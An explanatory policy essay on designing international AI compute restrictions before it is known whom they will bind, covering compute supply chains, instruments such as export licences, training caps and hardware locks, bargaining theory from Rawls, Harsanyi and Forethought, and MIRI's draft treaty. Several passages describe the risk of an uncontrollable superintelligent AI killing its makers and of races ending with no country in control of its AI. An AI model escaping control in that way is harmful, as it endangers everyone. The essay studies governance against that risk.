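# Designing international rules on AI compute before it is known who will be restricted

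## Compute, the ways of restricting it, and what is not yet known

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and link to work as one machine. Engineers measure a training run, in which a model learns from data, by its total number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the data publisher Our World in Data, the largest training run with a public estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

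Advanced AI needs a lot of hardware, so governments can influence who builds it by deciding who gets the hardware. A compute restriction is any rule that limits who may buy, host, rent or use AI chips, or how much computation they may use for a task. Some states already impose such restrictions on others, and several proposals would set them by treaty instead.

However, treaties take a long time to negotiate and bring into force. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, give the example of nuclear controls. Serious talks began seven years after the first American plan for international control in 1946, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years to negotiate, and it came into force a year later. Negotiators on compute may therefore have to write rules well before anyone knows which countries or firms they will bind.

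### Why governments can restrict compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these inputs on four properties and rates only compute high on all of them. Compute is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs at least 100 megawatts. Compute is excludable because a supplier can decline to deliver a chip, whereas anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated in very few companies.

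That last property matters most. Nvidia's designs provided over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the industry. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all have their chips made by TSMC, a manufacturer based in Taiwan. Three firms (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A supplier state is one that can cut others off because it has legal authority over a link in this chain or over the big cloud companies at its end.

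Counts of compute are inexact because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Epoch AI converts other chips into it by their top speed at low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity on the 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that capped holdings in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of the growth in agent capacity.

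Restrictions on compute have other gaps. A trained model needs far less hardware to run than it took to train, so a stolen copy can run on machines that no inspector would notice. Small specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute. Sastry and colleagues also warn that restrictions give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain. China is trying to build one, so far without much success. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises reports that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

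### Who has it now

World AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Roughly three quarters of it is in the United States. That widely repeated share comes from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025, which put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the data, estimates that they covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity but considers the national shares broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

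Newer figures rest on better evidence. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where they go next. Using these records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was higher for the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, according to a Taiwanese press report (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them were weaker models.

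China's total is the least certain of these numbers because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, about 12 percent of the world's, which is in line with the customs estimate.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at under 5 percent in 2025. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's share will be around 5 percent in 2026, rise to 8 percent in 2028 and fall back below 5 percent by 2031. Ownership is as concentrated as location. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent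 at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### The instruments

An export licence is permission that a seller must get from its own government before shipping chips to certain destinations. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It and several allies also control exports of the machines and components China would need to make such chips itself.

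Limits on cloud rental cover a gap in export licensing, because a firm that cannot import chips can still rent them abroad over the internet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a design in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company checks for that notice before providing the computing power. The obvious way to avoid this check is to rent in a country that has not joined the scheme.

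A cap on training runs sets a maximum number of FLOP for any one model. Existing law has used such numbers to trigger duties rather than to limit training. The European Union's AI Act puts stricter requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra's training compute was about 94 times the European threshold, which suggests how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

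Registration means keeping a record of every advanced chip, its owner and its location. A registry doesn't restrict anyone by itself, but inspectors would need one to tell whether a country held more chips than its allowance. Bernabei and colleagues imagine an international agency that tracks the flow of chips and compares it with what developers declare, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material.

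Locks built into hardware would let a chip report or block a computation. In one variant, several parties hold keys, and a large run starts only if all of them agree. It is not yet known whether any of this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Four unknowns

Negotiators meeting today would have most of these figures, but they would not know who will lead in AI when the rule takes effect, whom the rule will name, what will trigger it, or how severe its restrictions will be. These are separate questions, and a party may have a good idea about one of them and no idea about the others.

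Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead fragile. Their financial model compares ten countries as sites for a data centre. The United States ranks at or near the top, but if American projects slip by a year, it drops to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model ranks countries as places to invest, not by the quality of their AI, and the rising American share of new chips is evidence against a fragile lead. Still, a one-year delay in permits and grid connections would not be unusual.

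Malaysia shows why it is hard to predict which countries or firms a compute restriction will bind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A government that sees its country as a host for data centres could find that other countries want to restrict it as a transit route.

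A treaty restricting AI compute could take effect when somebody trains a model with a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁸ FLOP, or when a disaster occurs. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs keep that pace from GPT-6 Astra onwards, the leading developer would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the first half of 2028. If the trigger is instead a cyberattack in which criminals use a freely downloadable model to shut down a power grid, nobody can predict the date, and the pressure would fall first on whoever released the model, quite possibly a firm well behind the leader.

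The severity of a restriction can change even if its text does not. A treaty that froze a restricted party's chip holdings at their present level would be mild in the first month. But if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, after two years that party would have less than a tenth of its former share of it. Rules set by a single government can change even faster. In 2025, the United States tightened and then loosened its controls on one Nvidia chip, the H20.

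### Where a country or firm may end up

A position is where a country or firm stands when a restriction takes effect. Six matter for what follows.

| Position | What it means | An example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Controls chip design, chip manufacture, manufacturing equipment or cloud services | The Netherlands, home of ASML |
| Buyer | Purchases or rents compute that comes from elsewhere | Italy, which has no large AI cluster that is publicly known |
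| Host | Has data centres on its soil that foreign firms own or use | The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are partners in a planned 5-gigawatt campus |
| Leading developer | Trains the most capable models | OpenAI |
| Follower | Trains models of its own, some way behind | Mistral, in France |
| Restricted party | Has a compute restriction imposed on it | China, under American export controls |

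Most countries hold several positions at once. South Korea supplies much of the world's AI memory, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it among the American allies with no major AI cluster known to be operating. Countries also differ in whether their strength lies in their companies or their territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. Firms headquartered in Switzerland have a place in nine elements, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has a place in one through its firms and four through activity on its territory. A rule that binds companies by where they are registered would treat these two countries quite differently from a rule that binds facilities by where they are located.

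### Two veils

In the thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not, or which nation they will belong to. Since nobody can design the rules to favour themselves, the rules they would choose have a claim to be fair. Nobody has ever been in this position, and nobody needs to be, because the thought experiment is meant to test rules, not to describe a negotiation.

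The veil of uncertainty, an idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, is the real-world counterpart of Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind it know who they are but cannot predict how a lasting rule will affect them. An American diplomat knows that three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and cannot set that knowledge aside when negotiating, but may not know whether a cap on training runs will hold back American firms or their rivals in eight years' time. Rawls's veil therefore supports claims about what would be fair, while the veil of uncertainty supports claims about what self-interested parties might sign. Some parties can also be more uncertain than others, whereas Rawls's veil covers everyone equally by design.

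There are four competing views on how to write compute rules before it is known who will be restricted. The first is to agree early, on the argument that parties who do not know whether they will be restricting others or restricted themselves have less reason to hold out for either side. The second is to set a single limit for all developers, from the strongest to the weakest. The third is to give chips, cloud time or other benefits to countries in return for accepting limits. The fourth is to leave restrictions to supplier states, which can already cut others off and would remain free to decide when to do so.

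## The case for agreeing early, while nobody knows their place

The case for agreeing early rests on the logic of insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract against lightning damage only before lightning strikes, while the owner can still pay a small premium to avoid a small risk of financial ruin. Supporters of early agreements apply the same reasoning to governments. They argue that a government has a reason to seek terms it could accept whether or not it is restricted, but loses that reason once it knows which will happen.

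### Choosing by the average or by the worst case

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi worked out what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) defends the idea against Rawls. A man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it is only stating a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he compares capitalism with socialism as though he had the same chance of taking anyone's place, from the best-off to the worst-off. In a society of n people, that chance is 1/n. Harsanyi assumes the man would then maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Since every probability is 1/n, the total is society's average utility, so he picks the system with the highest average.

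Rawls starts from similar ignorance but has people choose by a different rule, called maximin. They pick the option whose worst outcome for them is least bad.

The two rules can favor different choices. Suppose that under open competition the six positions in the AI supply chain would be worth 100, 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 to the countries that hold them, and that under a treaty guaranteeing everyone some compute they would be worth 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 28. Harsanyi's chooser prefers open competition because its average is higher (45 against 38), while Rawls's chooser prefers the treaty because its worst outcome is better (28 against 0).

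Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. In his example, someone living in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however safe the flight or good the job. Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because a person who follows maximin behaves as though the worst outcome were nearly certain, even if they never think about the odds.

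Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he thought it rational only in the unusual case where people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and face other options that could have outcomes they could not accept. He later said that the last two conditions mattered most. The choice is also final, so people who choose the basic principles of their society cannot renegotiate later to make up a loss.

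Compute rules only partly meet these conditions. A country that accepts a poor allowance of chips for three years can ask for better terms in the fourth, and over a series of such deals it makes sense to judge them by their average outcome. But if the danger is permanent domination by another country, it would have no later chance to renegotiate, and Rawls's caution is easier to defend. Rawls rejected a global principle of distributive justice, so the claim that the country with the least compute should come first needs some other argument.

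Another of Rawls's arguments applies more easily to treaties. He held that people should not agree to a rule unless they could willingly keep it even if they ended up worst off, and he called the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. Negotiators could test any draft rules on compute by asking whether their own country would still comply if it turned out to be the one restricted.

### Why lasting rules are easier to agree on

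The veil of uncertainty goes back to earlier work by Buchanan and another economist, Gordon Tullock, on how people with opposed interests could agree on a constitution. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) starts with a self-interested person who has to choose the rules for a long series of later votes. This person cannot tell whether they will be on the winning or losing side of any given vote, so it isn't in their interest to favour a rule that serves one group. They look for a rule that works well for an average participant. Players who discuss the rules of a game before they start are in a similar position.

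Brennan and Buchanan later argued that a rule's effects are harder to predict when it covers many cases and lasts a long time. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk, but might accept a general ban on political interference in prices, because it is much harder to work out what that ban would do to the farm's income over twenty years. In the case of compute, everybody can see who would be hurt by a rule that bars one named Chinese company from buying foreign memory this year. Far fewer governments could say whether a rule that opens every developer above a certain size to inspection for the next twenty years would mostly burden their own developers or somebody else's.

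Buchanan and Tullock also list what a person would need to push for a self-serving rule instead. That person would have to foresee which issues will come up and how a general rule would settle them, and find an alternative that served them better by enough to outweigh its drawbacks on every other issue. They would also have to get everyone else to agree to it, and such plans usually fail at this step.

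However, Buchanan and Tullock's theory has little to offer a society with permanent coalitions, one of which already has a clear advantage. Members of a group that knows it is dominant "would never rationally choose" rules that gave weaker groups an equal say, at least on economic grounds. The United States, with about three quarters of the world's AI compute, looks a lot like such a group. Buchanan and Tullock argue that the theory still works if people can move between groups, so that those who are ahead now might later fall behind. The case for agreeing early on compute rules therefore depends on whether Americans can really imagine losing their lead.

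### A race between two powers

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a March 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, quantifies the argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The essay is about the period just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI would speed up its own development and change the world very quickly. Forethought argues that some good deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. This is a reply to the many people who think governments should postpone big, lasting decisions until after the explosion, when they will know more.

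Its main example is a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can dominate the loser. One of them will win and end up with 10,000 units of resources, and the other will end up with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, log₁₀(r) for r units, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning is then worth log₁₀(10,000) = 4, and losing is worth log₁₀(1) = 0.

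Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Its expected utility from racing is 4p, and China's is 4(1 − p). The certainty equivalent of the race is the guaranteed amount that a side values as much as racing. For the United States this is 10^(4p) units, because the logarithm of 10^(4p) is 4p. For China it is 10^(4(1 − p)) units.

A deal has to give each side at least its certainty equivalent. Whatever is left of the 10,000 units is the surplus, which the two can divide as they like:

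S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much. The surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
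| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At any odds short of certainty, both sides do better with some deal than by racing, but the terms have to become more unequal as the odds do. Half of the total is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70, so a side accepts an even split only if four times its chance of winning is no more than 3.70, which means a chance of at most 92.5 percent. Both sides therefore accept an even split as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

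At even odds, Harsanyi and Rawls would both recommend an even split, which raises average utility from 2 to 3.70 and the worst outcome from 1 unit to 5,000. They would disagree if the leader's odds were 99 percent, because a leader following Rawls's maximin rule would still accept half, while one maximizing average utility would not.

Forethought also favors such a deal for reasons that do not depend on what either power wants. A single winner could impose its own values on everyone and leave people nowhere else to go. With two systems, people could compare them, and the two could trade. Someone who is unsure which moral views are right should also be wary of staking the whole future on one of them. Terms agreed while the parties' prospects are similar are likely to reflect what is good for both, whereas later terms will reflect each side's power to threaten the other.

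### What waiting costs

Forethought argues that the surplus shrinks on average with every delay, whatever the odds are today, which is a reason not to wait until the odds are clearer.

Both sides share the same information and use it rationally, so the average of the estimates they might hold next year must equal the estimate they hold now. If they expected the American chance to go up, they would already have raised it. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale. The graph of S(p) is also concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is negative for every p. A shift towards certainty therefore takes more off the surplus than an equal shift towards even odds would add.

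Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 8,409 units. Next year's news is equally likely to lower that chance to 65 percent or raise it to 95 percent. News that favors China would add about 1,170 units to the surplus, bringing it to 9,577, while news that favors the United States would take away about 4,720, leaving 3,689. The average of the two is 6,633.

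The side that is ahead can still have a reason to wait. Suppose negotiators always divide the surplus equally. If they sign today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait, the United States gets either 5,186 or 8,154, a gamble worth about 6,503 guaranteed units to it, so it would rather wait. China, which is behind, would get either 4,814 or 1,846 by waiting. That gamble is worth only about 2,981 guaranteed units to it, so it would rather sign now.

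China can solve this by offering more. If it lets the United States have 6,700 units today and keeps 3,300 for itself, both countries do better than they would by waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to sign as early as they can, provided the side that is behind compensates the leader.

Forethought overstates the loss from delay when it describes the lost surplus as destroyed. The two sides still have 10,000 units to share next year, but a smaller surplus lets the leader insist on more of them. If both sides are sure they will sign next year anyway, waiting adds only risk about the terms. In the example, they lose about 516 units between them to this risk (10,000 minus 6,503 and 2,981), whereas the expected surplus falls by about 1,776. Delay causes a large loss only if it makes them likely to end up without a deal. That could easily happen, since a government that becomes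 nearly sure of winning may stop negotiating, but the formula for S(p) does not show it.

### From shares of the future to shares of compute

Although Forethought's two powers divide everything they will ever own, and a compute treaty divides only chips or the right to use them, the same insurance reasoning applies. A country that doesn't know whether it will lead should be willing to give up some compute in the futures where it has plenty, in return for some in the futures where it would otherwise have almost none. As in Forethought's case, an agreement also becomes harder to reach, and more one-sided, as one country pulls ahead.

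Forethought's example assumes that both powers hold 10 units before the race starts. The United States actually has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so an even split of chips would mean handing over a large part of what it already has. Nor can anyone infer p, a country's chance of dominating the world, directly from these holdings. A country with 72 percent of the chips could have a chance much higher than 72 percent, or the race could have no winner.

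Compute is also a means of winning the race, whereas the units in Forethought's example are the prize. Two powers could agree to share the prize without changing their odds of winning, but sharing chips would change those odds. Suppose a treaty raised China's share of world compute from 10 to 30 percent next year. The United States would give up some of its chance of winning as well as the chips, so it would want much more in return than the formula suggests. A treaty that capped both countries' training runs would avoid some of this, but it would leave chips idle, a loss that Forethought's example doesn't include.

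A treaty could get closer to Forethought's bargain by covering compute that nobody has built yet. World AI compute capacity has more than tripled each year, so most of the chips that will exist in two years are not yet in anyone's data centre. A government loses less at home by promising a share of future chips than by giving up chips its companies already use. The treaty would have to state the promise as a share of the world total, because growth would soon make a fixed number of chips trivial.

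Most countries are not in the race, so a second kind of deal in Forethought's essay would suit them better. Annie and Bob each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie cares only about her average. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values his gamble between 100 and 10 the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and the value of Bob's prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A supplier state could guarantee a cautious buyer a minimum number of chips in a shortage and charge it more when chips are plentiful. They would have to sign before they knew whether a shortage was coming.

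### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Forethought's result rests on several assumptions, and simple arithmetic shows how much each of them matters.

The two powers in this example agree on the odds, but real governments often don't, and each may think itself the favourite. A deal is still possible with considerable overconfidence. If each side believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each will want at least 3,981 units, which leaves 2,038 over. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, their demands add up to 12,619 units, more than there are to divide. The limit for a deal is again 92.5 percent each. Secrecy makes agreement harder, because a government knows more about its own best AI systems than its rival does. The rival might therefore take an eager offer as a sign of weakness and demand more.

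The result depends heavily on how much the two powers dislike risk. If they cared only about the average outcome, racing would be worth 10,001 units to them in total, one more than a deal could offer, and they would gain nothing by signing. Logarithmic utility, which is at the cautious end, implies that a United States with a 75 percent chance of winning would settle for anything above 1,000 units, a tenth of the total. It is hard to picture an American president accepting that. With square-root utility, which Forethought uses in a simpler example, the same United States would want at least 5,663 units. The surplus at even odds would fall from 9,800 to about 4,900, and both sides would accept an even split only if the race were fairly close, with the American chance of winning between about 30 and 70 percent.

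National leaders may not share their country's attitude to risk either. A leader who expects to leave office before the race ends suffers political damage now for making a concession and gets little of the benefit.

The surplus from agreeing early is largest if the winner of a race would take nearly everything. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the race at even odds would be worth 3,000 to each side, and the surplus would be 4,000. If they ended up with 7,000 and 3,000, the surplus would be only about 830. People who expect AI to change the balance of power gradually, as earlier technologies did, should see much less reason to hurry. Forethought also leaves out losses from the race itself, which would increase the surplus. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on promises about what countries will do after AGI, suggests that two leading nations might agree not to race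 and split the economic gains, partly because racing could make the AI less safe. If a race might end with neither country in control of its AI, racing is worth less to each side and the surplus grows.

The model has only two players, and each acts as one person. In theory, more players would make a deal more attractive. With five equal contenders, each has a 20 percent chance of winning and would settle for about 6 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,968. But all five would have to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a deal needs everyone's consent, each party has a monopoly on something essential and can hold out for most of the gain. They expect the most stubborn parties to get the most, and agreement in a large group to be almost impossible. This is a reason to start with two or three powers, although such a deal would leave out most of the countries it affects.

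Companies can also have different interests from their own government. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. If the US government promised away a share of future chips, it would be giving up something that belongs to those companies, and they could lobby against the deal or sue.

Forethought also assumes that the powers will keep their word. But once one of them is confident of winning, it has a strong incentive to break the deal, and Forethought is unsure whether anything could stop it.

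### Signing before understanding the stakes

The most serious objection to agreeing early is that people would bind themselves before they know what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes this from ordinary regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake, whereas parties who agree early may later see that their reasoning was bad at the time. For the same reason, most societies don't let children marry or take on debt.

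Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows the danger of trading away a claim before knowing what it is worth. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A poor country that gave up its right to large data centres for a few years of cheap cloud access could be in a similar position. The countries that understand least about what compute will be worth also have the greatest need for what richer countries offer them now.

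Even experts struggle to say what a quantity of compute is worth. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than compute measured in H100-equivalents, so a government that had bargained in those units would have given up more than it realised.

Forethought proposes several safeguards, including a cap on how much anyone can commit. For private deals, it suggests a limit of, say, 10 percent of a party's eventual claim on future resources. A cap like this also works surprisingly well for the two powers. Suppose each promises to put a tenth of whatever it ends up with into a common pool, which they split equally. The winner is left with about 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. At even odds, the race without a deal is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal raises that to about 2,180. The two therefore get more than 40 percent of the surplus while committing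 only a tenth of their resources. This is because the first few hundred units matter most to a loser, and giving them up makes little difference to the winner.

A small commitment is also easier for the leading power to accept. With a 90 percent chance of winning, a power with logarithmic utility values this limited deal at about 7,080 units, against 3,981 for racing and 5,000 for an even split. With square-root utility it would narrowly refuse, so the side that is behind might have to put in more than a tenth. In an equivalent deal on compute, each country would promise to give the other access to a modest share of its future capacity if it pulled far ahead.

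A second safeguard is a clause that voids the deal if a party badly misjudged it, given what that party could have known when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. Forethought suggests going further, so that the parties could name a future AI model in advance and let it decide whether the deal was badly conceived. It would be hard to tell a real mistake from the regret of a party that lost. In a compute treaty, the restricted party would always have a motive to claim a mistake, so a generous voiding clause could let it leave at will.

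An expiry date limits the damage without needing a judge. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be, and Forethought thinks this may be why they could sign at all. But a short term also weakens the insurance. If one country is far ahead when the treaty expires, the new terms will reflect its lead, and the other will lose its protection just when it needs it. Both may also race for a stronger position as the date approaches. A two-year compute treaty would give very little protection to a country that is behind, but a thirty-year treaty would have to cover uses of chips that nobody can predict now.

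Forethought would also require people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it, though it is hard to see who could test a government in this way. Overall, Forethought judges that allowing some early deals with safeguards is much better than allowing none. It considers power-sharing deals between major powers the most promising and the hardest to bring about.

In replies to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers suggested other agreements. One proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligent AI together, designed to pursue the good of everyone. The other answered that two countries willing to cooperate that closely should agree not to build one until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. This second proposal avoids much of the objection about signing too soon.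 The two governments would have to agree on what nobody may build yet and how to check compliance, and they could lift the limit later. They could do this without deciding now who will own what in the future or guessing what a share of it will be worth.

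## The case for one limit that binds everyone

If every developer faces the same limit, negotiators don't have to predict whom it will restrict. Whoever reaches it must stop, whether that is OpenAI, a Chinese rival or a company not yet founded. Governments can then discuss how much AI development is safe without first settling who will do it.

A single limit for everyone appeals most to people who think the main danger is losing control of an AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) said that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligent AI would kill its makers along with everyone else. On that view nobody can win the race, so a country gives up little by accepting the same limit as its rivals. People who expect the winner to stay in control of its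 AI have more reason to ask whom an equal limit would hurt.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) present the latest version, released in July, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to postpone superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which might take decades.

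The central rule, in Article IV, bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer needs approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and can train freely below 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without that limit, companies could keep greatly improving the models they had before the ban.

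These limits are very low by today's standards. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 940 times as much compute as the draft would allow. Many models were already over the limit in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 from China (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and because better algorithms make the same compute go further every year. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake now because the driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer.

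Article V would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor, and would give governments 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. In a talk three months before the draft came out, Scher set the threshold at eight.

The limits on training and on clusters fit together. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, but it would have to stop there like everyone else.

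Article VIII restricts research into faster AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If the agreement capped only compute, companies with few chips could keep advancing through better algorithms, so restricting research makes the limit more even in one way. But it would be hard on Chinese developers, who can't freely buy American chips and so have a special reason to look for methods that need fewer of them.

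### What members keep and what outsiders face

Countries that join would keep a good deal of access to AI. They could keep running existing models, so OpenAI could still sell access to GPT-6 Astra. Companies would still own their data centres. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation would stay legal. The agreement's technical body could also authorise training above the cap for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another. Buying the machines that make chips would be harder, because both the United States and China would have to consent.

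A country that stayed out normally could not buy chips or chip-making machines from members. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could restrict its trade and assets and refuse visas to its citizens. As a last resort, they could attack its data centres with cyber weapons or military force. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters.

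A country's outside option is what it gets if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. The draft deliberately makes this option very poor, because a halt fails if anyone capable of continuing does so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The limit therefore has to bind countries that never agreed to it. This makes it harder to argue that the limit is fair because countries accepted it, since a small country might sign only to keep its supply of chips.

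### Who can change the limit

These numbers will have to change as algorithms improve. Under the draft, the technical body would propose changes, and each member of an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could veto them. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

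Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If Mistral wanted to train a medium-sized model in France, either inspector could stop it. American and Chinese developers would need the other side's approval too, but their governments could retaliate against an unreasonable refusal, whereas France would have no inspector of its own. The technical body would pass everything it learned about other countries' runs to the American and Chinese governments.

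MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread this power more widely. Its council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected to represent the world's regions. A simple majority could approve new thresholds, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together. Exceptions to the cap needed two thirds of the votes. A developer that reported a medium-sized training run could normally go ahead if it heard nothing for 30 days.

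Scher and colleagues defend the new arrangement as reflecting who holds power over AI. They argue that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small council can act quickly and admit more members later. These are good reasons to think the two powers would prefer the new version. But it also lets two countries set a limit that binds everyone. In the sequence MIRI considers plausible, they would negotiate the limits first and other countries would join afterwards.

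Changes to the cap could also affect who has to obey it. The commentary on the draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the research ban did nothing to slow this, the Council would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to keep blocking models of the same capability. The lower cap would then restrict university laboratories with 16 chips, which had been free to train at that scale when the agreement began. A country that signed because the cap affected only foreign companies could later have to close projects at home.

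### One switch for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a limit that leaves less to anyone's discretion. His essay *d/acc* (2025) describes a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would turn to the pause only if convinced that liability was not enough.

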